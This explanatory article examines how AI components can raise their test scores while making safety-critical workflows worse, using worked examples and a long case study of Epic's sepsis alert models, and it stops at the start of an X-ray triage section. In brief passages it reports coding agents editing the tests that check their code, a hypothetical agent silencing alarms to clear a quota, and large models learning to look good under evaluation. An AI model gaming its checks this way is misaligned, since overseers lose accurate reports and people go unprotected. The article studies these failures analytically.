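# Proxy optimisation failures in AI components embedded in safety-critical workflows

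## How a component can pass its own test and fail the workflow

A proxy optimisation failure is a change to an AI system that raises the score used to judge it while the larger process around it becomes worse at preventing harm. Such failures matter most where AI does one job inside a process that people's safety depends on. Hospitals run models that warn of deteriorating patients, car makers fit software that decides when to brake, and software companies let AI agents edit the code behind services people rely on. People judge each of these systems by a score that is nearly always easier to measure than the safety it stands for.

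The problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Machine-learning researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a score in a way that does not serve the task behind it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives a human example, in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. The pattern is also common in AI research. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of systems that surprised their developers, several of them by following a task's literal wording but not its intent, or by getting round a limit that the developers had thought firm.

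### Component, workflow and safety purpose

An AI component is a model or agent that does one job inside a larger process run by people and other machines. For example, a railway might use a camera under a train to photograph the track and an AI component to mark the photographs that show a cracked rail. The workflow is the whole process around the component, including the camera, the engineer who reads the list of marked photographs, the crew that replaces the rail, and the rule that closes the line until the crew has finished. The safety purpose of the workflow, or of one step in it, is to prevent a particular harm, which here is derailment. The component metric is the score that people or software use to train, tune, select or judge the component, such as the share of cracks it finds in ten thousand test photographs. That share is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the railway is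 trying to achieve.

A component's good test score is weak evidence about the workflow unless we know where the component is used in it. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of structural heart disease, which doctors diagnose with an echocardiogram, an expensive scan. Emerging evidence suggests that AI can detect the disease from an electrocardiogram, which costs a twentieth as much. A hospital that runs the model only on patients for whom a doctor has already ordered the scan may save some scans, but it will not find people whose disease nobody suspects. The same model could find them if the hospital ran it on everyone who has an electrocardiogram. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) concludes more generally that safety is a property of the whole deployment and that no single metric of the model can capture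 it.

### The failure in two quantities

Call the component metric M. Call S the harm that the component prevents compared with the same workflow without it. If H₀ is the expected harm without the component, and H(c) the expected harm with version c in place, then

S(c) = H₀ − H(c).

A change from version c to version c′ is a proxy optimisation failure when

M(c′) > M(c) and S(c′) < S(c).

In the severe form S(c′) is below zero, and people would be safer if the operator took the component out.

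Suppose a factory has ten serious injuries a year without a warning system and six with one, so S is 4. The supplier then retrains the system. The retraining raises its accuracy on recorded data from 90% to 94%, but it also raises injuries from six to eight a year, so S falls to 2. This counts as a failure even though the system still prevents two injuries a year. If injuries had risen to eleven, S would be −1, and the factory would be safer without the system.

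*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an AI agent's performance with a "baseline value", which is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and treats anything lower as detrimental. This is a more natural threshold than the best possible agent, the usual comparison in theoretical work, because an agent can fall well short of the best and still be an improvement. Detrimental performance need not be catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline.

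A developer can compute M from stored data in an afternoon. Estimating S takes a trial or careful causal inference, because S compares what happens with the component to what would happen without it. This is why Joshi and colleagues want developers to treat medical AI as an intervention and judge it by what it changes for patients.

Monitoring M after deployment does not solve the problem either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a prediction model can harm patients while its predictions stay as good as before or get better. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side-effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, then treats only the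 patients with a good forecast, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped. They die sooner, and because the model had already forecast early deaths for them, its forecasts now separate the two groups more sharply. M has gone up and S is below zero, solely because the centre began to use the model.

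### What "optimising" can mean

The word covers three activities, and known cases differ in which of them applies.

Training is one form of optimisation. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the score on the training data improves, and then it stops. The finished model need not be an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of image classifiers, which are optimised for low error during training but generally do no optimisation themselves.

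Another is repeated tuning, in which a person or program changes a threshold, a delay or a supplier and keeps the change if the score improves. A hospital committee that moves an alarm threshold every quarter because staff complain about the noise is running a slow search, probably without thinking of it as one.

Some agents act to raise their scores while they work, using what they know about how the work will be graded. For example, some coding agents have altered the tests that were supposed to check their code.

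Skalse and colleagues define optimising as any search that produces successive candidates and tends to move towards higher scores, whether or not it ever reaches the best one. That covers all of these cases, none of which requires any intent, bad or otherwise. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarising earlier literature, attributes the gap between proxy and goal to the proxy itself, whatever the optimiser is trying to do, and adds that the gap widens as optimisation pressure grows. Which process is optimising still matters for repairs. Better training data will not help much if the damage comes from a committee's threshold, and if an agent can edit its own tests, its edit permissions need to change.

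### Inputs, permissions and constraints

A component's inputs, its permissions, or the limits engineers have built around it can let it score higher without making the workflow safer.

One cause is label leakage, where the inputs contain information that exists only because someone has already recognised the outcome. For example, a water company might train a model to predict pump failures from a maintenance database that records whether a technician has ordered spare parts. Technicians order parts when they hear a pump grinding, so this column predicts failure very well, but the model's alerts go out for pumps that somebody is already on the way to fix. A related problem is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the condition of interest. If most of the failed pumps in the database were at one site, the model could score well by learning the site code.

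A permission is an action that the component is able and allowed to take. Suppose a chemical plant has an agent handle alarms and scores it by the number still open at the end of each shift. The agent can send a technician or silence the alarm. Silencing is quicker, so the agent does that and ends the shift with no open alarms while a tank is still leaking. Kasneci and Kasneci describe more generally how permissions turn a mistake that would otherwise have been wrong text into a change in the world.

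An architectural constraint is a limit built around the component, such as a delay, an alert quota or a fallback mode. Suppose a highway agency can inspect twenty bridges a month. A program chooses them and is scored by the share of inspections that find a defect. After a few rounds of tuning, the program picks old bridges that are already on the repair list. Nearly every inspection finds a defect, but a newer bridge with a hidden crack goes uninspected. The quota causes this failure. If inspectors could visit every bridge on a longer list, the old bridges would not displace the newer one.

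### Ten thousand patients and 500 alerts

A hospital alarm can score well on its own test yet produce few useful alerts. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are in danger from a condition that early treatment can stop. Staff have recognised 80 of the 100 and are treating them, but the other 20 remain unrecognised. The hospital is choosing between two detectors, each limited to 500 alerts because nurses can follow up only so many. Detector A flags 76 of the 80 recognised patients and 4 of the 20 unrecognised ones. Detector B flags 40 of the recognised patients and 16 of the unrecognised ones.

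Two standard measures of the component are sensitivity, the share of real dangers that it flags, and positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are real dangers.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised patients flagged (of 80) | 76 | 40 |
| Unrecognised patients flagged (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| False alarms | 420 | 444 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 56% |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 11.2% |
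| Share of unrecognised cases found | 20% | 80% |

A purchasing committee that looks at sensitivity and positive predictive value will buy A, even though B finds four times as many of the patients the staff had missed. Nurses work through 125 alerts to find each missed patient with A, and about 31 with B.

Calculating S from these counts requires assumptions about treatment. Suppose prompt treatment saves half of the newly found patients from serious harm, alerts about recognised patients change nothing, and answering 500 alerts keeps nurses from other beds often enough to harm three people. Then S is 4 × ½ − 3 = −1 for A and 16 × ½ − 3 = 5 for B. A hospital that replaces B with A would improve both of its scores, but it would go from preventing five injuries on balance to causing one.

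An alert about a recognised patient can still help if it hurries a doctor who suspected the condition but had not yet acted. Suppose an alert prevents harm p when it concerns a missed patient and q when it concerns a recognised one. A then prevents 76q + 4p and B prevents 40q + 16p, so A prevents more harm if q is more than a third of p, which could be true in some hospitals. Sensitivity cannot show whether A or B prevents more harm, because it counts both kinds of patient alike. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined the first version of the Epic sepsis model, a widely used hospital alarm, for this weakness. They think predictions made after staff have recognised the illness may be of limited use, but they concede that records do not readily show whom the staff would have missed.

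A more sophisticated score does not help by itself. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) recommend net benefit, which counts a model's true positives and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by the harm they cause. Detector A has more true positives and fewer false alarms than B, so it has the higher net benefit at any weight, unless the analyst first excludes the patients whom staff have already recognised.

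B's advantage is that it makes different mistakes from the staff. Staff and detector both miss 16 endangered patients with A and 4 with B. Research on people who make decisions with AI advice is consistent with this. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the human and the AI in an ideal team would make mistakes that overlap as little as possible. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) reports that models trained for the expected result of the whole team can make better teammates than models trained for accuracy alone.

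Sensitivity and positive predictive value depend on where the hospital sets the cut-off for an alert. Researchers who want a score that doesn't depend on the cut-off usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient in danger higher than a random safe patient, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, three patients in danger and three safe patients can be paired in nine ways. A model ranks the six from highest risk to lowest: danger, safe, danger, danger, safe, safe. The first patient in danger ranks above all three safe patients and the other two rank above two each, so seven of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.78. After retraining, the ranking is danger, danger, safe, danger, safe, safe, which puts eight pairs in the right order and raises the AUROC to 0.89.

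But suppose staff have missed only one of the three endangered patients, and the old model ranked her first while the retrained model ranks her fourth. Nurses with time for two alerts would reach her only if they used the old model. Van Calster and colleagues rightly defend the AUROC as a clear measure of how well a model separates two groups, but they also hold that no AUROC, however high, is enough to call a model useful.

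### Goodhart's variants and hackable rewards

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) helps to sort such cases by distinguishing four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. In the regressional variant, which affects every inexact metric, selecting for a high proxy also selects for everything else that affects the proxy. If a metric is the goal plus random noise, for example, the top scorers are partly good and partly lucky. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. Altering pupils' marks, for example, doesn't teach them anything. The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. The stock example, possibly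 a legend, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The choice of detector A is a regressional case. A's 80 true positives comprise 76 patients who were already recognised and 4 who had been missed, while B's 56 comprise 40 and 16. A committee that selects on the total is therefore selecting mostly for detections of already recognised patients, which do no good. The silenced alarm at the chemical plant is a causal case, since the agent sets the metric directly. One could also call it adversarial if one credits the agent with goals, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together.

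Skalse and colleagues asked a stricter question: when could optimising a proxy make things worse at all? They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and reward functions, each of which gives every policy an expected total J. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

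Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, raising the proxy never reduces the number of clean rooms. If it counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner is worse off. Detectors A and B present the same conflict, because M ranks A higher and S ranks B higher.

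The main theorem states that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. When the set of policies is finite, unhackable proxies that meet neither condition always exist. If a proxy is hackable, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but a given search may never find that change. The paper therefore notes that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

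Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the definition too restrictive to be useful in practice and offer another. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under the base policy. One of their examples is a simulated highway with a few automated cars among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times while people drive as usual, but cars optimised for it blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely and left drivers on the ramps stuck. If the base policy stands for the workflow without the component, reward hacking in this sense is the severe form, where S is below zero. Their definition excludes the milder case in which S falls but stays positive, which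 can still injure people in a hospital or a factory.

### Errors, breakdowns and attacks

Some harms involving an AI component are ordinary errors rather than proxy optimisation failures. For example, a detector with 80% sensitivity misses one danger in five, and its metric includes those misses. If an update makes the detector miss more, the metric drops and somebody can ask why.

A breakdown is easy to recognise because the score collapses or disappears, as when a camera ices over or a server stops. Reward hacking is harder to spot. In large AI models, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the model learns to look good under evaluation and rarely fails at the task completely. An operator who watches only the score will therefore see good results.

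A proxy optimisation failure can happen when everyone involved is acting in good faith, whereas an outside attack requires an attacker. In prompt injection, for instance, somebody hides instructions in a document or web page so that a model will follow them when it reads the text. Marklund and colleagues make a similar distinction between an agent that seeks the opposite of what people want and one that causes harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Attacks and proxy failures are harder to separate in practice, because an intruder can exploit the same permission to silence alarms that an agent might use to meet a quota.

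Drift is harder to distinguish from proxy optimisation failure. An unmodified component can lose its value because the patients, staff or equipment around it have changed, while its score on last year's data stays the same. S falls in both cases, but in drift no change to the component raised M. An investigator who finds harm despite a good score therefore has to establish what changed and when.

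## Sepsis alerts that relied on doctors' own orders

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Each hour of delay in treatment is linked to a 4% rise in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But sepsis is hard to spot because its early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in milder illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," says the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

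A sepsis alert is software that reads a hospital's electronic records and warns staff when a patient's risk looks high. Nearly all of its value comes from warning them early. A warning that comes before anyone suspects sepsis can bring treatment forward by hours, but a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns little from one. Epic Systems makes the records software in many US hospitals and a widely used sepsis alert. In a 2021 statement published by TechTarget, the company said that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves and that its model is there for the harder cases they might miss.

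Early treatment helps some patients more than others. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) covers 34,087 patients, about 40% of whom had only possible sepsis. Few patients in that group went on to develop sepsis, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to the group. An early alert that is usually wrong can therefore lead to a lot of unnecessary treatment.

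### A score with antibiotic orders among its inputs

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model. It multiplies each input x by a weight β, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ.

Training finds the weights that best fit past patients, subject to a penalty on large weights. An input therefore gets a large weight only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. At the University of Michigan, the model scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic advised hospitals to set the alert threshold between five and eight.

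The model has about 50 inputs, as Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*. They include vital signs, laboratory results, earlier hospital visits and orders for medications such as antibiotics.

Suppose, for example, that training gives an antibiotic order a weight of 1.5. The order multiplies the patient's calculated odds of sepsis by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A patient with a calculated risk of 2% goes to 8% as soon as her doctor places the order, although nothing in her body has changed. If the alert threshold is between 2% and 8%, the alert will appear within 20 minutes of the doctor's decision to treat her.

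The labels used in training had a similar problem. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 validation of the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. An antibiotic order could therefore be both an input to the model and part of the label it was trained to predict. If clinicians missed a patient's sepsis, the hospital would not have billed for it, and the training data would have labelled that patient as not having sepsis.

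### The 2021 validation

Epic's documentation reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1. University of Michigan researchers tested it independently and reported 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations examined involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

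The model did even worse at the job Epic had described. It found 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, which is 7% of all the sepsis patients in the study and the figure given in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model flagged 843 sepsis patients, so staff had already caught nearly four in five of them. Staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find each one they had missed, compared with eight to find any patient with sepsis.

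Epic replied that finding those 183 patients could save lives. It also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before deployment and had chosen a threshold that flags many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but would not have changed the AUROC. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

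### Moving the cut-off

Kamran and colleagues asked how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Of these, 3,766 (4.9%) met a composite of two official US definitions of sepsis. They excluded patients who arrived with sepsis because it was already too late to predict it.

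No record shows when a doctor first suspected sepsis, so the researchers treated four kinds of order as signs of suspicion: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which test for microbes) and lactate tests (which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The most common first order was the lactate test.

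The researchers then gave each hospitalisation a single score, the highest that the model had produced before a cut-off time, and moved the cut-off.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

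When the cut-off is discharge, the test measures whether high scores and sepsis occur in the same patients at any point in their stay. They do, but the high score may come days after the diagnosis. Kamran and colleagues dismiss these predictions as clinically meaningless.

The figure researchers usually report ends the count when the patient meets the sepsis criteria, so it tests whether the model can foresee that event. But doctors often act before the criteria are met. If a doctor orders a blood culture at noon, the score jumps at 12.20 and the patient meets the criteria at one o'clock, the model gets credit for a prediction even though the doctor acted first.

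The strictest cut-off counts only predictions made before anyone had acted on a suspicion of sepsis. With that cut-off, the model's AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. It flagged about 750 of the 3,766 sepsis patients in time, compared with nearly 3,000 over the whole stay. Its positive predictive value was 5%, almost exactly the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so nurses who followed these early alerts would have done about as well by choosing patients at random.

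An order is only a proxy for a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A doctor might request a lactate test for some other reason, and a later sepsis warning could then be new information. But the paper also reports separate results for different orders. Even if only antibiotics and fluids count as recognition, the model's AUROC is 0.55, barely better than guessing. If only the two diagnostic tests count, it is 0.49.

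Other researchers often use the middle row of the table. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and obtained an AUROC of 0.65 for version 1, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. It used 0.62 for the Michigan study. Even this low average therefore includes credit for some patients whom doctors were already treating.

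### The objection that early predictions have less data

Any model might do worse early in a stay because the record contains less. The sepsis patients in the Michigan study had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues tested this objection by sorting the patients into five groups according to the number of orders available when treatment began. In every group, version 1 performed worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, though the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. Limited data can therefore explain part of the drop, but a drop remains among patients with similar amounts of data.

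The researchers also built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but not clinicians' orders.

| | Before sepsis criteria | Before any sign of treatment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline did not use orders, so its drop of 0.09 probably reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier from less information. Version 1 dropped by a further 0.06, which is a rough estimate of how much its performance depended on clinicians' behaviour. The estimate is rough because the two models also differ in other ways. If so, the objection accounts for more than half of version 1's drop, but version 1 still added nothing useful before treatment began.

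The comparison also nearly meets the definition of a proxy optimisation failure. A hospital choosing by the usual test would pick Epic's model, which scored 0.62 against the other model's 0.60, but Epic's did worse before treatment, scoring 0.47 against 0.51. The harm would arise because staff can answer only so many alerts, and alerts for patients who already have antibiotic orders would displace alerts for patients whose sepsis is unrecognised. However, both pre-treatment scores are close to chance. The study establishes that the usual metric counts the wrong detections, but whether S fell is unknown because nobody has measured how patients would fare under each model.

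### Epic's reply

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows, with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns S rather than M, but the two figures are not equally reliable. The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and because staff paying more attention to sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. The 40 minutes matches a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients. According to Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control, the alert in that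 trial also went to a pharmacist.

The trial and the Michigan results can both be right, since an alert can speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, particularly if it brings in a second person whose job is to supply the antibiotics. But an alert may also come too late to speed up treatment. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a study of 226 emergency patients in which many of version 1's alerts came well after the antibiotic order, and several patients with sepsis never triggered one.

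### Version 2

Epic had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the critical validation appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The company replaced its earlier definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data. Version 2 consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs still include medicines the patient has received.

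*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had first trained it on local data. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran silently on the same patients, which allowed a direct comparison. Version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

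The researchers then repeated the kind of test that version 1 had failed, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2's AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. This is a real improvement and good evidence that version 2 does more than repeat what doctors have already decided.

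The Sepsis-3 definition limits what the result can show. Researchers who apply it to hospital records infer a suspected infection from a body-fluid culture and repeated doses of antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody tested or treated cannot count as a sepsis case. If version 2 flags such a patient and staff ignore the alert, it counts as a false alarm. The cases therefore exclude patients whose sepsis staff never recognise, the ones an alert could help most. Live alerts can also prompt the cultures and antibiotics on which the label depends. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when version 2 arrived and all four systems had previously used version 1 alerts.

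The reported accuracy also leaves out many patients who became septic soon after arrival. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, because they had no usable score. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30.1% at the University of Michigan.

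Leaving these cases out is reasonable for judging the scores the model does produce, but a hospital has to include them to know how many of its sepsis patients the alert will catch. The study set its thresholds so that version 2 would flag 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory.

### One verdict per stay or one per score

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a three-day stay generates 288 scores. Encounter-level scoring gives one result per stay, based on whether the highest score before the onset of sepsis, or before discharge if there was no sepsis, crossed the threshold. Prediction-level scoring evaluates each score separately by whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, called the horizon.

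Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold ten hours after she arrives, stays high for two hours and then falls, and she develops sepsis at hour 60. At the encounter level, this is a success with 50 hours' warning. At the prediction level with a four-hour horizon, the eight high scores are false alarms, and the 16 low scores in the last four hours before onset are misses. The more sensible verdict depends on how the score is used. A team that keeps a watchlist of at-risk patients might be glad of the early signal, but a nurse deciding at hour ten whether to call a doctor would find no sepsis.

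Wong and colleagues report both kinds of score, and the ranges below cover their four sites.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Evaluations per sepsis case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per encounter | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Each score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 25–44% | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 22–42% | 3–5% | 21–35 |
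| Each score, sepsis by the end of the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 19–31% | 13–26% | 4–8 |

Sepsis is very rare in any given four-hour window, so even a useful alert can have a positive predictive value of only 2 to 4%. At Michigan, a score above the threshold was about six times as likely in the four hours before sepsis as at other times, and at Emory it was about 15 times as likely. These alerts therefore help predict sepsis, unlike version 1's early alerts in the study by Kamran and colleagues. Staff still have to answer them, and at Michigan they would check 69 to find one patient about to develop sepsis.

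Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a much wider gap between the two methods. They used both to evaluate version 2, without local training, on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 with one verdict per patient and 0.62 when they judged each prediction over the following eight hours. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one.

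They argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. It therefore ignored an alert triggered three days before a patient's sepsis began, though a nurse would have had to respond to it. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. The analyst can also choose the eight-hour window only by knowing when sepsis began, which staff at the bedside don't know.

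The prediction-level figure of 0.62 is far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues report. Local training may explain some of the difference. The method probably matters too, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model can raise its AUROC by giving new arrivals higher scores if an analyst pools all hours together, but not if each patient is compared only with others at the same hour.

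Evaluating a model once per hospital stay can also lower its score. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave the model much more time to assign them a high score. This may help explain why version 1 scored slightly below 0.5. The baseline model had the same disadvantage, so the comparison between the two models is still valid.

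Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and the mute can then block alerts during the hours when a warning would have been useful. The mute is an architectural constraint meant to protect nurses' attention. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing strategies for the same purpose, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

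### Rival definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. Sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 under the Medicare definition to 5,832 under Sepsis-3. The choice of definition alone could therefore change the AUROC a vendor reports by 0.09.

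The mix of patients matters at least as much. About two-thirds of the people in the study went home from the emergency department without being admitted. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Much of the higher figure therefore comes from distinguishing people well enough to go home from those who are seriously ill, which doctors can often do unaided.

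Dutta and colleagues also repeated the pre-treatment test and report no significant loss of accuracy. The Sepsis-3 result is limited evidence, because they set onset at the culture or antibiotic order, so stopping the count at those orders removes few scores or none. When they stopped at the first lactate order, which is not part of that definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The Medicare definition gives a fairer test because its onset time depends on vital signs and organ function, and accuracy fell only slightly when the count stopped at culture and antibiotic orders. Version 2 did much better than version 1 on this test, though doctors' orders may still influence its scores.

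Even a correct prediction of Sepsis-3 may come later than a doctor would want. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At two of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, version 2's median warning came later than that, 1.9 and 4.2 hours before onset. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a model can predict its label well and still prompt treatment late.

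Version 2 still did better than version 1 wherever researchers ran the two side by side, but many hospitals have stayed with version 1. In May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 healthcare organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August 2025, version 2 had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations were still running version 1, three years after Epic released its replacement.

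## X-ray triage that recognised patients already treated

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A small one may heal without treatment, but a large one can kill. Late diagnosis is especially risky for patients on ventilators, according to *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026). The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that a doctor inserts between the ribs to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on later X-rays, just as an order for antibiotics shows up in the hospital record.

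Chest X-rays often wait in a queue for a radiologist, and the safety purpose of triage software is to shorten the wait for urgent patients. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such tool, CXRDetectAI. According to the FDA's summary (2026), the software marks a film "critical" if it detects a pneumothorax or fluid around the lung, and "routine" otherwise. Specialists can then read the critical films first. The software removes nothing from the queue, so a radiologist will still read a film that it wrongly marks as routine.

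### What a flag does to the queue

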